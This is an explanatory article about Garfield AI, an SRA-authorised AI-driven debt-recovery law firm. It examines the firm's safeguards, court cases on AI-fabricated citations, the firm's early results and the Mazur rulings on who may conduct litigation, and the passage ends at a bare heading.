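Mondaq's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* objected that clients would rely on a system they could not question or fully understand, and raised concerns about the right to appeal. The concern about appeals seems misplaced, because a judge still decides any disputed claim and the usual routes of appeal remain. The concern about relying on the system is stronger when it turns a creditor away, because someone told that their claim is out of time may give up without knowing that the software misread a date.

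Discussing LawFairy in 2026, Sönke Lund questioned whether existing complaints systems were ready for disputes in which "no individual lawyer exercised judgement", Thomas reported. Garfield avoided this problem at first because Young checked everything, but it could arise once he checks only a sample.

Mondaq also warned of a two-tier justice system, with standardised services for people on low incomes and personal advice for the wealthy. This is not a strong objection for an unpaid £2,000 invoice, since the creditor's realistic alternative is often no lawyer at all. It would be stronger for a tenant facing eviction. Julie Bishop, director of the Law Centres Network, whose members help such tenants, told Law360 that Garfield's services would not suit their clients. Bishop compared the system to a supermarket self-checkout, which became popular because staff are always nearby when it goes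 wrong. But Bishop added that if people who can help themselves use such tools, law centres will have more time for those who need someone "by their side".

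## The safeguards and what each one does

The SRA wanted Garfield's clients to be as well protected as those of any other firm. In its news release, it described eight safeguards meant to achieve this. Some bind every law firm. Others are features of Garfield's system that the firm reported to the SRA, and the firm could change those more easily.

### Conditions, rules and assurances

The Law Gazette reported that the SRA had "made several conditions", including that the system must not propose case law and must have the client's approval for every step. In its release, the SRA wrote that it had "sought reassurance" on some points and checked others, but it did not call anything a condition.

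The choice of word matters because "condition" has a legal meaning. Under rule 3 of its Authorisation of Firms Rules, the SRA can impose a condition when it authorises a firm or later, if it thinks doing so is in the public interest. It also needs a reason, such as a likely risk to clients or a need to monitor the firm. The SRA could easily have made the bar on case law a condition.

The SRA doesn't appear to have set special terms for Garfield. The terms in the firm's entry on the SRA's register are standard. Garfield must follow the general conditions for licensed bodies and any other obligations imposed by law or the SRA's rules, and it may do some financial work connected with its legal work. The general conditions come from an older rulebook, in which the SRA told every authorised firm to comply with its regulatory obligations. The register entries for Moriarty Law and Garrick Law, two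 other licensed firms, set out the same general conditions in the same words.

The SRA can impose very specific conditions. Solicitor News reported that the SRA required one solicitor to send in his firm's anti-money-laundering policy and training records every year and to obtain a quality accreditation by 31 December 2025. The SRA also gave its reasons. That case concerned an individual, but nothing similar has appeared for Garfield.

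The Law Gazette was probably using "conditions" in the everyday sense, to mean assurances the SRA wanted before it authorised the firm. The register isn't conclusive, because the SRA and the firm may have agreed terms privately. For example, Young says they agreed a six-month stealth roll-out, which isn't in the register.

On the published evidence, none of the eight safeguards is a formal condition:

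| Safeguard | Harm it addresses | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| No proposing of case law | Invented or irrelevant cases in court papers | Assurance |
| Client approval of every step | Action the client did not want, or wrong facts | Assurance |
| Quality checks on work | Mistakes in letters and claims | Assurance, on top of a general duty of competence |
| Confidentiality | Leaks of a client's business or legal position | General rule, with an assurance about methods |
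| Avoiding conflicts of interest | A firm acting against its own client | General rule, with an assurance about methods |
| Closer oversight during the launch | Early faults repeated across many claims | Assurance |
| Named solicitors answerable for outputs | Nobody to hold responsible | General rule |
| Compulsory insurance | A firm that cannot pay for its mistakes | General rule |

A firm breaches the terms of its authorisation if it breaks a condition, but may not if it drops an assurance. If Garfield let its system cite cases next year, no published term would forbid it. The SRA could still add a condition if it had grounds. It can also revoke an authorisation that it granted because of misleading or inaccurate information, normally after at least 28 days' notice, but an assurance that was true in March 2025 was not misleading when the firm gave it, even if the firm later abandoned it.

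Neither the SRA nor the firm has published the text of the assurances. They also haven't said how the system blocks case law, what share of documents a lawyer must check, what error rate would be acceptable, or whether the firm has to tell the SRA before changing any of this. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the firm is complying with its assurances.

### The bar on case law

The SRA singled out case law because it is "a high-risk area" for language models. In a debt claim, the ban on case law matters most for the skeleton argument, where lawyers usually cite cases.

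How well the bar works depends on how the firm enforces it. The weakest method would be to instruct the LLM not to mention cases. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered a tax tribunal's suggestion of a similar safeguard, telling AI tools not to answer when unsure, and did not think it materially reduced the risk. Ordinary code could do better by searching each draft for the standard reference numbers of English judgments, though it would have more difficulty catching a case mentioned only by name.

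The court's *Ayinde* judgment of 6 June 2025, a month after the SRA announced Garfield's authorisation, dealt with two cases. In one, a pupil barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. The reference number of one belonged to a real judgment about a charity's business rates. The barrister denied using AI to draft the document, and the court could not establish where the cases came from. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. Garfield's bar would have stopped all five citations, but not another error in the same document, which described a council's power to house someone as a duty.

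The other case, a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank and a related company, shows a gap in the bar. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the rest did not support the argument. One fake judgment was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. The client had done the research with public AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. Garfield's bar covers what the system proposes, but a builder could ask a chatbot for helpful cases and paste the answer into his account of the dispute. The system, or Young, would then have to notice the cases and remove them.

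The problem continued after the High Court's warnings. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), usually called *Munir*, the judges noted a considerable increase in fictitious cases in the second half of 2025. A solicitor had filed grounds that his brother had drafted and he had not checked. They contained four false citations. In a linked case, an immigration adviser could not explain how a nonexistent judgment had got into his document, and guessed that he had clicked on Google's AI mode by accident. The judges tried Google's AI themselves and, by rewording the same question, got several different panels of judges for the same imaginary case.

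The Upper Tribunal has since changed its claim form for judicial review. The lawyer must now sign a statement that every case cited exists, can be found from its reference and supports the point made. The form doesn't apply to small claims, which go to the county court, but the statement is a useful list of what a system would have to verify before it could cite cases safely. Checking that a case exists is easy to automate, but a person or system has to read the case properly to check that it supports the point.

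A registered foreign lawyer lost his right to practise in 2026 after failing on that last requirement, among others. He represented himself in *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026), which the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal heard on 29 July. He originally faced a charge over a conviction for employing a client who had no right to work. Rose (2026), in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, reported that he used AI to write his defence, which misquoted cases and cited two for points they did not support. When the SRA's barrister objected, he used AI to write the reply, which also contained false material. The tribunal, which had not dealt with hallucinations before, said it would have struck him off for either the conviction or the AI errors alone.

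He said in his defence that he "simply did not have the expertise to verify the AI output". Most of Garfield's clients don't have that expertise either, which is a good reason to keep cases out of the documents rather than include them and ask the client to check them.

### What the bar leaves exposed

The bar on proposing case law would not have helped in the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), because the AI invented a rule, not a case. A judge had asked the law firm Pinsent Masons what power he had to release a liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to the firm's AI program, which produced the full text of a rule granting that power. The real rule with that number covers who may apply to replace an administrator.

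The program's answers came with repeated warnings to check the wording on the government's legislation website, a check that would have taken a few minutes. The junior solicitor apparently never made it. A partner with over 25 years' experience said the letter looked "good to go" without looking up the rule. A senior associate then gave it only a cursory review because the partner had already approved it. Neither reviewer knew that AI had been involved.

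The judge said he could not find the rule. The firm replied that the quotation had only been a summary. He did not find this credible, and concluded that the first letter was misleading about the law and the second about how the first came to be written. Pinsent Masons referred itself to the SRA and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs.

Mason observed in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* that most earlier offenders were individuals using AI without much oversight, whereas this was a large firm with money to spend on safeguards and recent training in AI. The case is therefore a fair test of what a well-run firm's checks can miss.

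Garfield's coded rules offer some protection here because the system inserts statutes from a stored copy. That works if the copy is up to date and contains the right provision. It offers less protection when an LLM paraphrases the law in a letter, for example by telling a debtor that he has lost his right to complain about the work.

Facts are a bigger worry, because most small debt claims depend on them. Slaughter and May, a City law firm, noted that the system drafted four witness statements for the client who won at trial in May 2026. A witness statement should contain what the witness remembers. Suppose a builder types that the customer agreed to the extra work "on the phone, early March". An LLM could tidy this into a statement that the customer "confirmed the price by telephone on 3 March". No case or statute is wrong, but the builder may now have to defend a date he never gave, in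 front of a judge who is deciding whether to believe him.

The bar also disadvantages some clients. Suppose the builder finished the extension but left a few defects, and the customer refuses to pay anything. Whether the builder can claim the price less the cost of repairs depends largely on past cases. The system can set out the facts and the sum, but it can't propose cases that would support him. If the customer has a lawyer, only the customer's papers will contain precedents.

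This is less serious than it sounds for most claims. A district judge will know the common authorities, and a client can pay a barrister to cite others. Young may also have to raise cases himself, because solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases they know of that are likely to affect the result, as the High Court explained in *Ayinde*. The restriction applies to the system, and nothing in the SRA's release suggests that it relieves a solicitor of this duty. But Young can only mention a case if he has read the papers closely enough to see that it matters, which is less likely if he checks only a sample.

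### What the client approves

Client approval is meant to stop the system acting on its own. Legal Futures reported that users must review the facts in a letter and approve each later step. If the system issued a claim without the client's agreement, the client could have to pay a court fee, lose a customer and face a counterclaim.

This is a good check on facts that the client knows. A plumber will probably notice if the letter names the wrong customer or demands £3,000 for a £2,000 job. Legal mistakes are harder for clients to spot. Few would object if the system applied the ordinary 8% interest to a debt between two businesses, even though such debts have their own rules. Clients may also stop reading closely after finding nothing wrong with a chaser, a letter before action and a claim form. They could then miss a mistake in the reply to the defence, where it could do most damage.

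Requiring the client's approval before the system acts can cause harm as well as prevent it. If the client is on holiday and not reading messages when the hearing fee is due, the system can only send reminders, and the court will end the claim if the fee is late.

A client's approval does not clear the solicitor of blame either. In the case against the Qatari bank, the client accepted responsibility for the false citations and tried to absolve his lawyer. The High Court held that checking was still the lawyer's job and referred the lawyer to the SRA.

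Clients carry some risk themselves, because claim forms and witness statements include a statement that the contents are true. Putting false material before a court can be contempt, with a maximum sentence of two years, but only if the person knows the material is false or lacks an honest belief that it is true. Carelessness is not enough, so a builder who misses an error when skimming a draft is unlikely to be in contempt, though one who spots the invented phone call and signs anyway might be.

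### Checking the documents

A lawyer's review is supposed to catch the legal errors that clients miss. The rules require a lawyer with at least three years in practice to supervise every firm's work. Garfield's assurance went further. Young would read everything during the launch, then move to what he called "risk-based sampling".

Sampling can work well, but a small random sample will miss most errors. Suppose the system produces 1,000 documents, ten of which contain a serious error. A lawyer who reads a random 100 will on average see one of the ten, and the other nine will go out. Risk-based sampling is better because it sends the lawyer the documents that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if they were, such as replies to a counterclaim. But it depends on knowing in advance where the errors will be, so a misread date on a clean-looking invoice might never reach the lawyer.

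Catching one error in a sample can still protect many clients. If a reviewer finds that the system is using an out-of-date interest rate, the firm can correct the rule and search for every other letter it affected. A conventional firm would have more trouble finding the old files in which a solicitor had repeated the same mistake.

By April 2026 Young had begun to doubt the value of the human check, telling Thomas that lawyers rarely needed to adjust the system's work and that the human reviewer "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". *Cork v Smith* gives him some support, because two experienced lawyers approved a letter containing an invented rule, and each review made the letter look safer than it was. A reviewer can also introduce errors by changing something that was right.

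But corrections may be rare because the drafts are very good or because the reviewers have stopped looking hard. The firm could find out which by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. Until it publishes evidence like that, the rarity of corrections is weak evidence for removing the reviewer. The failure in *Cork v Smith* was that both lawyers read the letter but neither compared the quotation with the rule. In *Ayinde*, the High Court called checking against the source "the critical safeguard", and a computer can do this reliably for quotations from statutes.

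The SRA said that closer oversight during the launch would help to identify problems. That is sensible for software, because a fault can affect hundreds of claims before anybody notices. But a defended claim can take a year or more to reach a hearing, and Young said he had agreed on six months of oversight with the SRA. That period would have ended in September 2025, eight months before the firm's first trial win. It would have tested many chaser letters, which take minutes to produce, but few, if any, trial bundles. Neither the SRA nor the firm has published a date or a standard for ending the oversight.

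### Confidential papers and conflicts of interest

In a debt claim, the firm may hold sensitive information besides the invoice, including the customer's address, messages about the quality of the work, and the lowest sum the client would accept. A debtor who learned that sum would have no reason to offer more.

All solicitors must keep client information confidential. Using an LLM adds the risk that client documents go to the company that runs the model. The adviser in *Munir* had pasted client emails and Home Office decision letters into ChatGPT. The Upper Tribunal said that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool" such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and gives up legal privilege (the right to keep communications with a lawyer out of evidence). It contrasted such tools with closed ones such as Microsoft Copilot.

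The tribunal's description of the technology is imprecise. ChatGPT is not open source, and text typed into it isn't published on the internet. The practical questions are whether the provider keeps the text, who can see it, and whether the provider uses it to train later models. Business contracts normally restrict all three. Young has described Garfield's model as "enterprise grade", which suggests such a contract, but the firm has not published the provider's name or the terms.

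Clients could also undo the protection themselves. A builder who doesn't understand a draft reply might paste it into a free chatbot to ask what it means. On the tribunal's reasoning, he could then lose privilege in the document, however careful the firm had been.

The rules on conflicts stop a firm from acting for clients whose interests clash. The obvious check in a debt claim is to compare the debtor with the firm's list of clients. Software should do this well when the debtor and the client are both companies, because each company has a unique registration number. Matching is harder with individuals, who share names and move house, and with businesses that don't trade under their legal name. A debtor can also become a client later, so one check at the start isn't enough. The firm has not explained what its system does when it finds a match.

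Another conflict comes from the firm's fees. Garfield charges for each document, so it earns more when a client continues a claim than when the client drops it or settles early. Solicitors paid by the hour have the same incentive. Garfield's fees are small, but if its system slightly favoured continuing, that bias would affect every case.

### Who answers for mistakes, and with what money

The SRA's rules already make solicitors accountable for work that others do on their behalf, and the SRA said that this covers everything Garfield's system produces. The Upper Tribunal took a similar view of AI errors in *Munir*, saying it made no difference whether a false citation was produced by "a hapless trainee or by ChatGPT", because the qualified lawyer in charge had to check the document. The tribunal added that supervisors who let a junior's false citations through are likely to be more culpable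 than lawyers who fail to check their own work.

Young therefore cannot blame the software, and the software does not present itself as a lawyer. When the Law Gazette's diary column asked the system in June 2026 why it had become one, the reply included the words "I am not a lawyer".

Personal responsibility gives Young a strong reason to prevent errors, but it doesn't help him find them. It also relies heavily on one person, who holds both of the firm's compliance posts. The rules make this easy for small firms, because the SRA automatically treats a lawyer who manages a firm as fit to be its compliance officer if the firm's turnover is no more than £600,000 and the lawyer has a clean record and holds no such post at another firm.

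Insurance is there in case the person responsible can't pay. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (2014) told the Legal Services Board that a firm's policy must cover all civil liability from its legal practice, with few exclusions. For a licensed company, the regulator sets the minimum cover at £3 million per claim, plus the cost of defending it.

The £3 million insurance limit is 300 times the largest debt Garfield handles, so it should be enough for any one client's claim. But a software fault could affect many clients, and insurers can sometimes treat many losses from related mistakes as one claim. The limit would then cover 300 lost debts of £10,000, or 1,500 of £2,000. At Garfield's size, only a very widespread fault would cause losses that large, but the risk would grow with the number of clients.

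The policy also protects clients if the firm is in financial trouble. Lockton's *The advantages of solicitors’ minimum terms and conditions*, an insurance broker's guide, explains that the insurer must pay the excess (the first part of a claim, which the firm normally pays) if the firm does not pay it within 30 days. If the firm closes, cover continues for six years, even if nobody has paid the premium for it.

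### What a client can do after an error

Acting quickly matters most at first, because the client may still be able to save the claim. Correcting a draft costs nothing, but once the court has issued the claim, the client may have to apply to amend it, or to restore it if the court has struck it out. The client can ask the firm to do this at the firm's expense.

The next step is a complaint to the firm. At Garfield, that probably means asking Young to judge work he was responsible for. A client who is still unhappy can go to the Legal Ombudsman, a free service independent of the firm. Under the Legal Services Act, the Ombudsman can tell a firm to apologise, refund or reduce its fees, pay compensation or put the mistake right. Individuals and very small businesses can use the service, but large companies, including some of Garfield's clients, can't.

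The firm's insurance must cover compensation that the Ombudsman orders, but not a refund of fees. Garfield would have to pay any refund itself, which should be manageable when a letter costs £7.50.

The client can also claim damages from the firm for negligence, and the insurer pays if the firm is liable. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Indemnity insurance rules* require the firm to give the client its insurer's details for this purpose. The client must prove that the firm fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused a loss. If the error destroyed a £2,000 claim that had a 60% chance of success, the loss is about £1,200, plus any wasted fees.

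For most clients, the Ombudsman is a better route than a negligence claim. A £1,200 claim against Garfield would normally go to the small claims track, where the client could not recover a lawyer's fees, the same problem that made the original debt hard to pursue. Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine* (2026) predicts the "inevitable rise of a new breed of professional negligence claims" after *Cork v Smith*, and it may be right about large commercial cases.

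All of these remedies depend on the client discovering the error. A builder who loses at trial will at least ask why, but if the system wrongly turns a builder away, the builder may never find out, and nobody else has a reason to look at the file again.

Debtors have fewer options than the firm's clients. Someone who owes nothing can defend the claim and report the firm to the SRA, which can discipline a solicitor but doesn't award damages. The Ombudsman mainly serves a firm's clients. Young argues that debtors benefit from Garfield because they receive properly presented claims. That is true when the debt is real, but a well-drafted demand may also make someone more likely to pay money they don't owe.

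## The first year of work, May 2025 to spring 2026

Young told the American Arbitration Association that he had planned a quiet launch, so that some claims could get well through the courts and he could see how the system performed at each stage. The publicity of May 2025 cut the quiet period short. Legal Futures reported that the firm issued its first claim forms that summer, so for its first few months it sent only letters.

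Lawyers made up about two-fifths of the users at that point. Since "more than a dozen" law firms had joined, the total was probably a few dozen. Most of the law firms were chasing their own unpaid bills, which Young said City firms tend to treat as an annoyance. The other users ranged from sole traders to large companies and included private doctors whose patients' insurance had not covered the full cost of treatment. The doctors always sent a polite chaser before anything more formal.

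On Litigating AI, Young said that new users would try one, two or three debts, then add many more, and that some worked back through six years of invoices. Others began putting every invoice on the system once it was overdue by a set time. In the case he called the firm's "crown jewel", a user who expected a court fight spent four minutes and £7.50 plus VAT on a letter before action, and the debtor paid about £7,000 within weeks. This was his best result, so it is weak evidence of what users typically recover.

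### Young still checks every document

Long said on Litigating AI that Young checks documents on an internal panel, which shows the client's conversation with the system and the client's uploaded files. He can compare a date in a draft with the invoice it came from, and contact the client if something is missing.

Young had not made his planned move to risk-based sampling by August 2026. In October 2025, Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reported that a qualified solicitor, meaning Young, was still checking each document before it went out. He told Thomas in April 2026 that a lawyer checked documents "where LLMs are used to create" them. That is slightly narrower, since it could exclude letters that the coded rules assemble alone. In July, *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) described him as the firm's "oversight layer". The Chinese magazine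 中国新闻周刊 reported in August that he was the firm's only lawyer and personally reviewed everything the system generated.

Owens (2026) gave a conflicting account in *A British AI law firm just won a court case*, writing that the system prepared the papers for the firm's first trial "without any human lawyer involvement". Owens may have meant that no lawyer drafted them. Young's own statements are more consistent, although nobody outside the firm has confirmed them.

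Young probably hasn't needed to sample mainly because the firm is still small. It had handled about 700 claims by August 2026, or roughly ten a week since the first users arrived, and one solicitor can read that many claims' letters. Young told Legal Futures that he would recruit more solicitors if there were too many documents for him to read, and that he would add automated checks to the human one. This plan is more cautious than the one he announced at the launch.

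Reading every document may also be expensive. At £295 an hour, the guideline rate for an experienced solicitor outside London, the £7.50 fee for a letter before action pays for about 90 seconds of reading, and the £2 fee for a chaser pays for about 24. 中国新闻周刊 reported that Young gets through some documents in seconds. That is probably long enough to check a chaser, but not to compare a letter with a contract and a string of emails. If the firm grew to a thousand claims a week, it would have to charge more, read faster or leave some documents unread.

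The firm's record so far reflects the work of both the system and a solicitor with more than 25 years in the profession, so it can't show how well the system would do alone.

### 600 claims and £500,000

The firm published its main results in June 2026, when it announced its first contested win. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, users had started more than 600 claims, worth about £30 to £10,000 each. The firm had "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000 in just over a year.

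Dividing one figure by the other gives about £830 for each claim started. That would be a good return on a £7.50 letter, but the average is hard to interpret because "resolved" is vague. If a creditor settles a £2,000 claim for £1,500, the firm could count either sum, and it has not said which. It might also count a debt that the creditor dropped after hearing the debtor's side, or a judgment that the debtor has not yet paid. Owens reported the whole £500,000 as recovered, which is a stronger claim than the firm made.

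A few large users may also account for much of the total. Young said that some businesses had collected tens of thousands of pounds each within the first few months. If ten businesses had collected £20,000 each, they would account for two-fifths of the £500,000, and the average for the other users would be well below £830.

Young told Legal Futures that 70% to 80% of the firm's letters before action lead to payment or some other resolution short of litigation, an experience he said it had "in common with many other law firms". The system's letters therefore seem to work about as well as other firms' letters, and its advantage is price. Some of these debtors would presumably have paid after another phone call from the creditor, but without a comparison group nobody can say how many.

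中国新闻周刊 reported that debtors defended about 1% of the 700 claims, or about seven, and that only one had gone to trial. Young had quoted a higher rate of 2% to 5% from official statistics, but that rate probably covers only claims that reached court. If letters settled 70% to 80% of the 700, between 140 and 210 claims were left. Seven defences would be 3% to 5% of those if every remaining creditor went to court. Some will have given up, so the share of court claims defended would be higher.

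Because only one claim had reached trial by August 2026, the firm had not lost any. The published figures leave out several other things:

- how many creditors abandoned a claim after the letter failed
- how many the system turned away, and whether it was right to
- how much of the money reached creditors' bank accounts, including after default judgments
- how many clients or debtors complained
- how many mistakes Young corrected before a document went out

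The firm could probably supply most of these numbers. Long told the American Arbitration Association that the system tracks everything users do, and that the firm produces reports on their progress that its regulator must find "pretty unusual". Young said the firm also had quarterly check-ins with the SRA. The regulator may therefore know much more than the public does. Neither it nor the firm has published the reports.

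Even on the most generous reading, the firm has dealt with very little of the problem it set out to solve. The lowest estimate Young quotes for small debts that go uncollected each year is £6 billion, and £500,000 is less than a hundredth of 1% of that. This is understandable for a first year with one lawyer, but the public benefits the SRA hoped for depend on the firm becoming many times larger.

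### The Dispatches test

The only public comparison between the system and a human lawyer took place on television. On 20 October 2025, Channel 4's current affairs series Dispatches broadcast *Will AI Take My Job?*. *TV review* (Manfredi, 2025) described the programme as a series of experiments pitting human workers against AI. In the legal experiment, a client owed a builder £4,500 and refused to pay. The system and Charlotte Jaques, a trainee solicitor at Summerfield Browne, each prepared a claim form and particulars of claim.

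According to Legal Futures, Jaques took four hours, which cost £1,080 at £225 an hour plus VAT, while the system took less than ten minutes and cost £120 including VAT. Legal Cheek's *Channel 4 pits AI against trainee solicitor in legal drafting showdown* put Jaques's time at "over three hours".

Zainab Zaeem, an associate director at the same firm and Jaques's supervisor, then judged the two sets of papers without knowing who had drafted which. She chose Jaques's because they contained more information. She called the system's papers "a good attempt", but said a judge "would have to ask quite a few questions". Legal Cheek reported that the system had failed to mention that a WhatsApp message can amount to a binding contract. Zaeem still thought the system's papers were good enough to put before a judge, and said both sets had impressed her. The builder said he would choose the AI because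 of the price.

The omission could matter a lot if the customer denies there was a contract. The system's bar on proposing case law doesn't excuse it, because particulars of claim don't have to cite a case to state that the messages formed the agreement. But a small claims judge can ask questions, and a builder who was there can answer them.

Zaeem told the Law Gazette that her analysis was "detailed and objective", and she had no reason to be unfair. But she supervised one of the two contestants, so she may have unconsciously recognised the trainee's style or preferred her own firm's layout. Any such bias would have favoured Jaques, which makes her preference weaker evidence but her view that the system's papers were usable somewhat stronger evidence.

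In October 2025 the system turned a real building dispute into papers that a litigator from another firm found acceptable, at about a ninth of the cost. One claim isn't enough to establish an error rate or to show how the system handles a counterclaim or messy facts. Neither Legal Futures nor Legal Cheek reported whether the ten minutes included Young's check.

The price gap depends partly on Summerfield Browne's rates. At the £142 guideline rate for trainees outside London, Jaques's four hours would have cost about £680 with VAT, still more than five times the system's price. The system's fee was £100 before VAT, twice the £50 that Law360 had reported for these documents and £20 more than the fixed sum a winner can normally recover on a claim of this size.

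Even if Zaeem was right about the quality, the builder's choice was sensible. Jaques's papers cost £960 more, and the builder could not have recovered the difference by winning. To be worth that on a £4,500 debt, they would have had to raise his chance of winning and collecting by about 21 percentage points. Better particulars might do that in a few cases, but probably not in most.

A more useful experiment would use perhaps 30 claims of different kinds and several assessors from unconnected firms. It would also include papers that creditors had written themselves with a general chatbot. Few people owed £4,500 will pay £1,080 for a claim form, so the chatbot is the system's more realistic competitor.

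### Does the human check still help?

Young had suggested to Thomas that the human check was becoming a risk, because a lawyer rarely had to adjust the system's work. He gave more evidence in *Olivia Dhein*, an episode of Garfield AI's podcast whose guest is the lawyer leading work on integrating generative AI at Baker McKenzie, a large international firm. Twice, Young said, he had read a draft and wondered where the system had found something, then reread the client's documents and found that it had picked up a relevant point in small print that he had missed. "So now Garfield's checking me effectively," he concluded.

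These stories are good evidence that the system sometimes reads small print better than a careful solicitor, but weaker evidence against having a solicitor check its work. Both times, Young was puzzled by a correct point, went back to the source and left the point in, so his check did no harm. His reviews would make the documents worse overall only if he introduced more mistakes than he corrected, and he has not described a case in which he introduced any.

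Dhein compared models with human reviewers in disclosure, the stage of large cases in which lawyers sort documents by relevance. She had heard that junior reviewers have F-scores of about 0.7 and that models score between 0.7 and 0.9. An F-score combines the share of relevant documents a reviewer finds with the share of the reviewer's selections that are relevant. If her figures are right, models already match or beat junior reviewers at sorting, though she said the advantage did not extend to more senior reviewers. Sorting thousands of documents is also a different job from deciding whether one letter states a client's case correctly.

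She also pointed out that the profession has never measured how often human lawyers make mistakes. Young told the American Arbitration Association that the SRA had said a product working at the level of "a reasonably competent human" would be more than good enough. Without an error rate for human lawyers, neither the SRA nor Young can say whether the system has reached that level.

The barrister who took over the firm's first trial found that the system had miscalculated the interest, 中国新闻周刊 reported, and sent the papers back for correction. If Young had reviewed them, as he says he reviews everything, he missed the error. This suggests that a slow check by someone who has to defend the figure in court is more reliable than a quick human check. A Law Gazette feature in June 2026 likewise blamed poor checking for Pinsent Masons' invented insolvency rule, calling it "a failure of governance,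 not technology".

Planting errors in drafts would show how alert a reviewer is. To estimate how many real errors get through, the firm could ask a second solicitor to read the same drafts independently. Suppose Young finds eight errors in 500 documents, the second solicitor finds six, and four of them are the same. The second solicitor caught half of Young's eight, which suggests that the six are about half of all the errors. The usual estimate of the total is therefore eight times six divided by four, or 12. Together they found ten different errors, so about two remain. The true number could be higher, because an error that is hard for one lawyer to see is often hard for another.

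The firm would also need to record every change a reviewer makes and have someone else judge whether it improved the document. It should report the results separately for each type of document, since a reviewer might add nothing to a £2 chaser letter but a great deal to a reply to a counterclaim. With only about seven defended claims by August 2026, the firm does not yet have enough of the harder documents to tell whether review improves them.

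## The Mazur rulings on who may conduct litigation, September 2025 to June 2026

Four months after the SRA announced Garfield's authorisation, the High Court ruled on a dispute over an unpaid legal bill. An employee without a practising certificate had started the claim under a solicitor's supervision, and the judge held that supervision did not entitle uncertified employees to conduct litigation. Garfield's system also starts claims under a solicitor's supervision and has no practising certificate, so people asked whether the ruling affected the firm.

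### An unpaid bill and the man who signed the claim

Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart hired the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys in 2023 and then refused to pay its fee. *Case Digest October 2025 No. 19* (Heyl, 2025) gives the fee as £54,263.50. The firm instructed Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors, which specialises in debt recovery, to sue them. According to the Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), Goldsmith Bowers issued the claim through Money Claims Online, and its "Head of Commercial Litigation", Peter Middleton, signed the particulars.

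Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves throughout, discovered that Middleton had no practising certificate. He had been suspended as a solicitor since 2008, and Goldsmith Bowers employed him with the SRA's permission. His supervisor, the solicitor Robert Ashall, told the court that the firm had several unauthorised staff who issued claims in support of its solicitors, and that this was "the norm in commercial debt recovery". Ashall also reported the matter to the SRA, which replied in December 2024 that an authorised firm's employees could do reserved work. A county court judge relied on that reply when he let the claim proceed.

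On appeal, Mr Justice Sheldon asked the SRA and the Law Society for their views, and the SRA abandoned the position it had taken in its reply. He had little statutory guidance because, as the SRA's *Mazur and conducting litigation* notes, the Legal Services Act doesn't expressly say how an authorised person should supervise someone who supports them. On 16 September 2025 he ruled that an unauthorised employee may support a solicitor who is conducting litigation, but may not conduct it, even under the solicitor's supervision. The firm's own authorisation was not enough, because the employee needed one too.

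He declined to decide which of the two Middleton had been doing, partly because Middleton was not a party to the case, so firms had a rule but no example of how it applied. A paralegal who drafts a claim form, gets a solicitor's approval and then files it appears to be providing support. A paralegal who files claims all month, with a solicitor reviewing a few of them afterwards, appears to be committing a crime. Many real arrangements fall between these. Just over two weeks after the ruling, Phillips (2025) wrote in *The provision of legal services after Mazur & Stuart* that the distinction "remains elusive".

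### Young's three arguments

Young replied on Garfield's website in late October. As Legal Futures reported, he argued that the software cannot conduct litigation because it is not a "person" under the Act, and that a qualified solicitor checks each document before it goes out. He added that much of the firm's work takes place before litigation begins.

Software is not a person, so it cannot commit the offence. But when a claim reaches the court, somebody has issued it. Clients are entitled to conduct their own cases, but Young and the SRA had agreed during the review that the firm would be conducting litigation, which leaves either the firm or Young as the issuer.

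The firm is licensed to conduct litigation, and this is arguably enough. Sheldon's requirement for a second authorisation applied to a firm acting through an employee. If no employee issues the claim, nobody else needs to be authorised. On this reading, though, a licensed firm could use software to issue thousands of claims that no lawyer had seen, while a firm would break the law if a clerk with 20 years' experience issued one. A judge would probably try to avoid that result. In *Ndole*, a 2018 case about an unlicensed company that served a claim form for a client, the Court of Appeal said substance had to prevail over form.

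The argument about persons therefore shows that the software isn't committing an offence, but a human or a company must still conduct the litigation lawfully. Whether Young does so depends on his checking.

Young's strongest argument was that a solicitor checks each document. Under the High Court's ruling, the safest course was for a solicitor to approve every court document before it was used. The Law Society later proposed this as the legal test, saying that a solicitor must adopt a claim form as their own work before it goes out, and Young's routine already met that standard.

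But this argument depended on Young approving every claim. If he had switched to checking only a sample in the autumn of 2025, as he had planned at the launch, he would have had to rely on the untested argument about the firm's licence. The Law Society wanted courts to examine what each person actually did, so a solicitor who clicked "approve" without reading the claim would have had trouble showing that the work was his.

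**Work before a claim is not reserved.** Young cited the High Court's March 2023 decision in *Baxter v Doble* for this. ICLR's law report, *Baxter v Doble and another* (2023), describes a legal executive and her company who drafted, filed and served court documents for a landlord seeking possession of a property. Neither was authorised. The barristers' chambers note *Conducting Litigation?*, from 5 Pump Court, explains that the Law Society and two other bodies had the chance to make submissions because the issues were of wider importance. Mr Justice Cavanagh found that filing the claim and arranging service of later documents amounted to conducting litigation. The executive and her company escaped liability because they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they were committing an offence.

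*Baxter* is thus a warning to anyone who issues claims for customers without a solicitor, as an unlicensed version of Garfield would. Young's conclusion about pre-litigation work is still sound. The Court of Appeal later listed such work among the tasks unlikely to count as conducting litigation, citing the 2015 case *Heron Bros*.

Most of Garfield's cases end at the letter stage, and Young told Legal Futures that much of the firm's work was therefore "not within the regulatory framework in any event". That goes too far for a firm with an SRA licence, because the SRA's codes require firms to supervise all the legal services they provide, including demand letters. The argument also doesn't cover the cases that go to court, which are why the firm needed its licence.

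### A sales opportunity for Garfield

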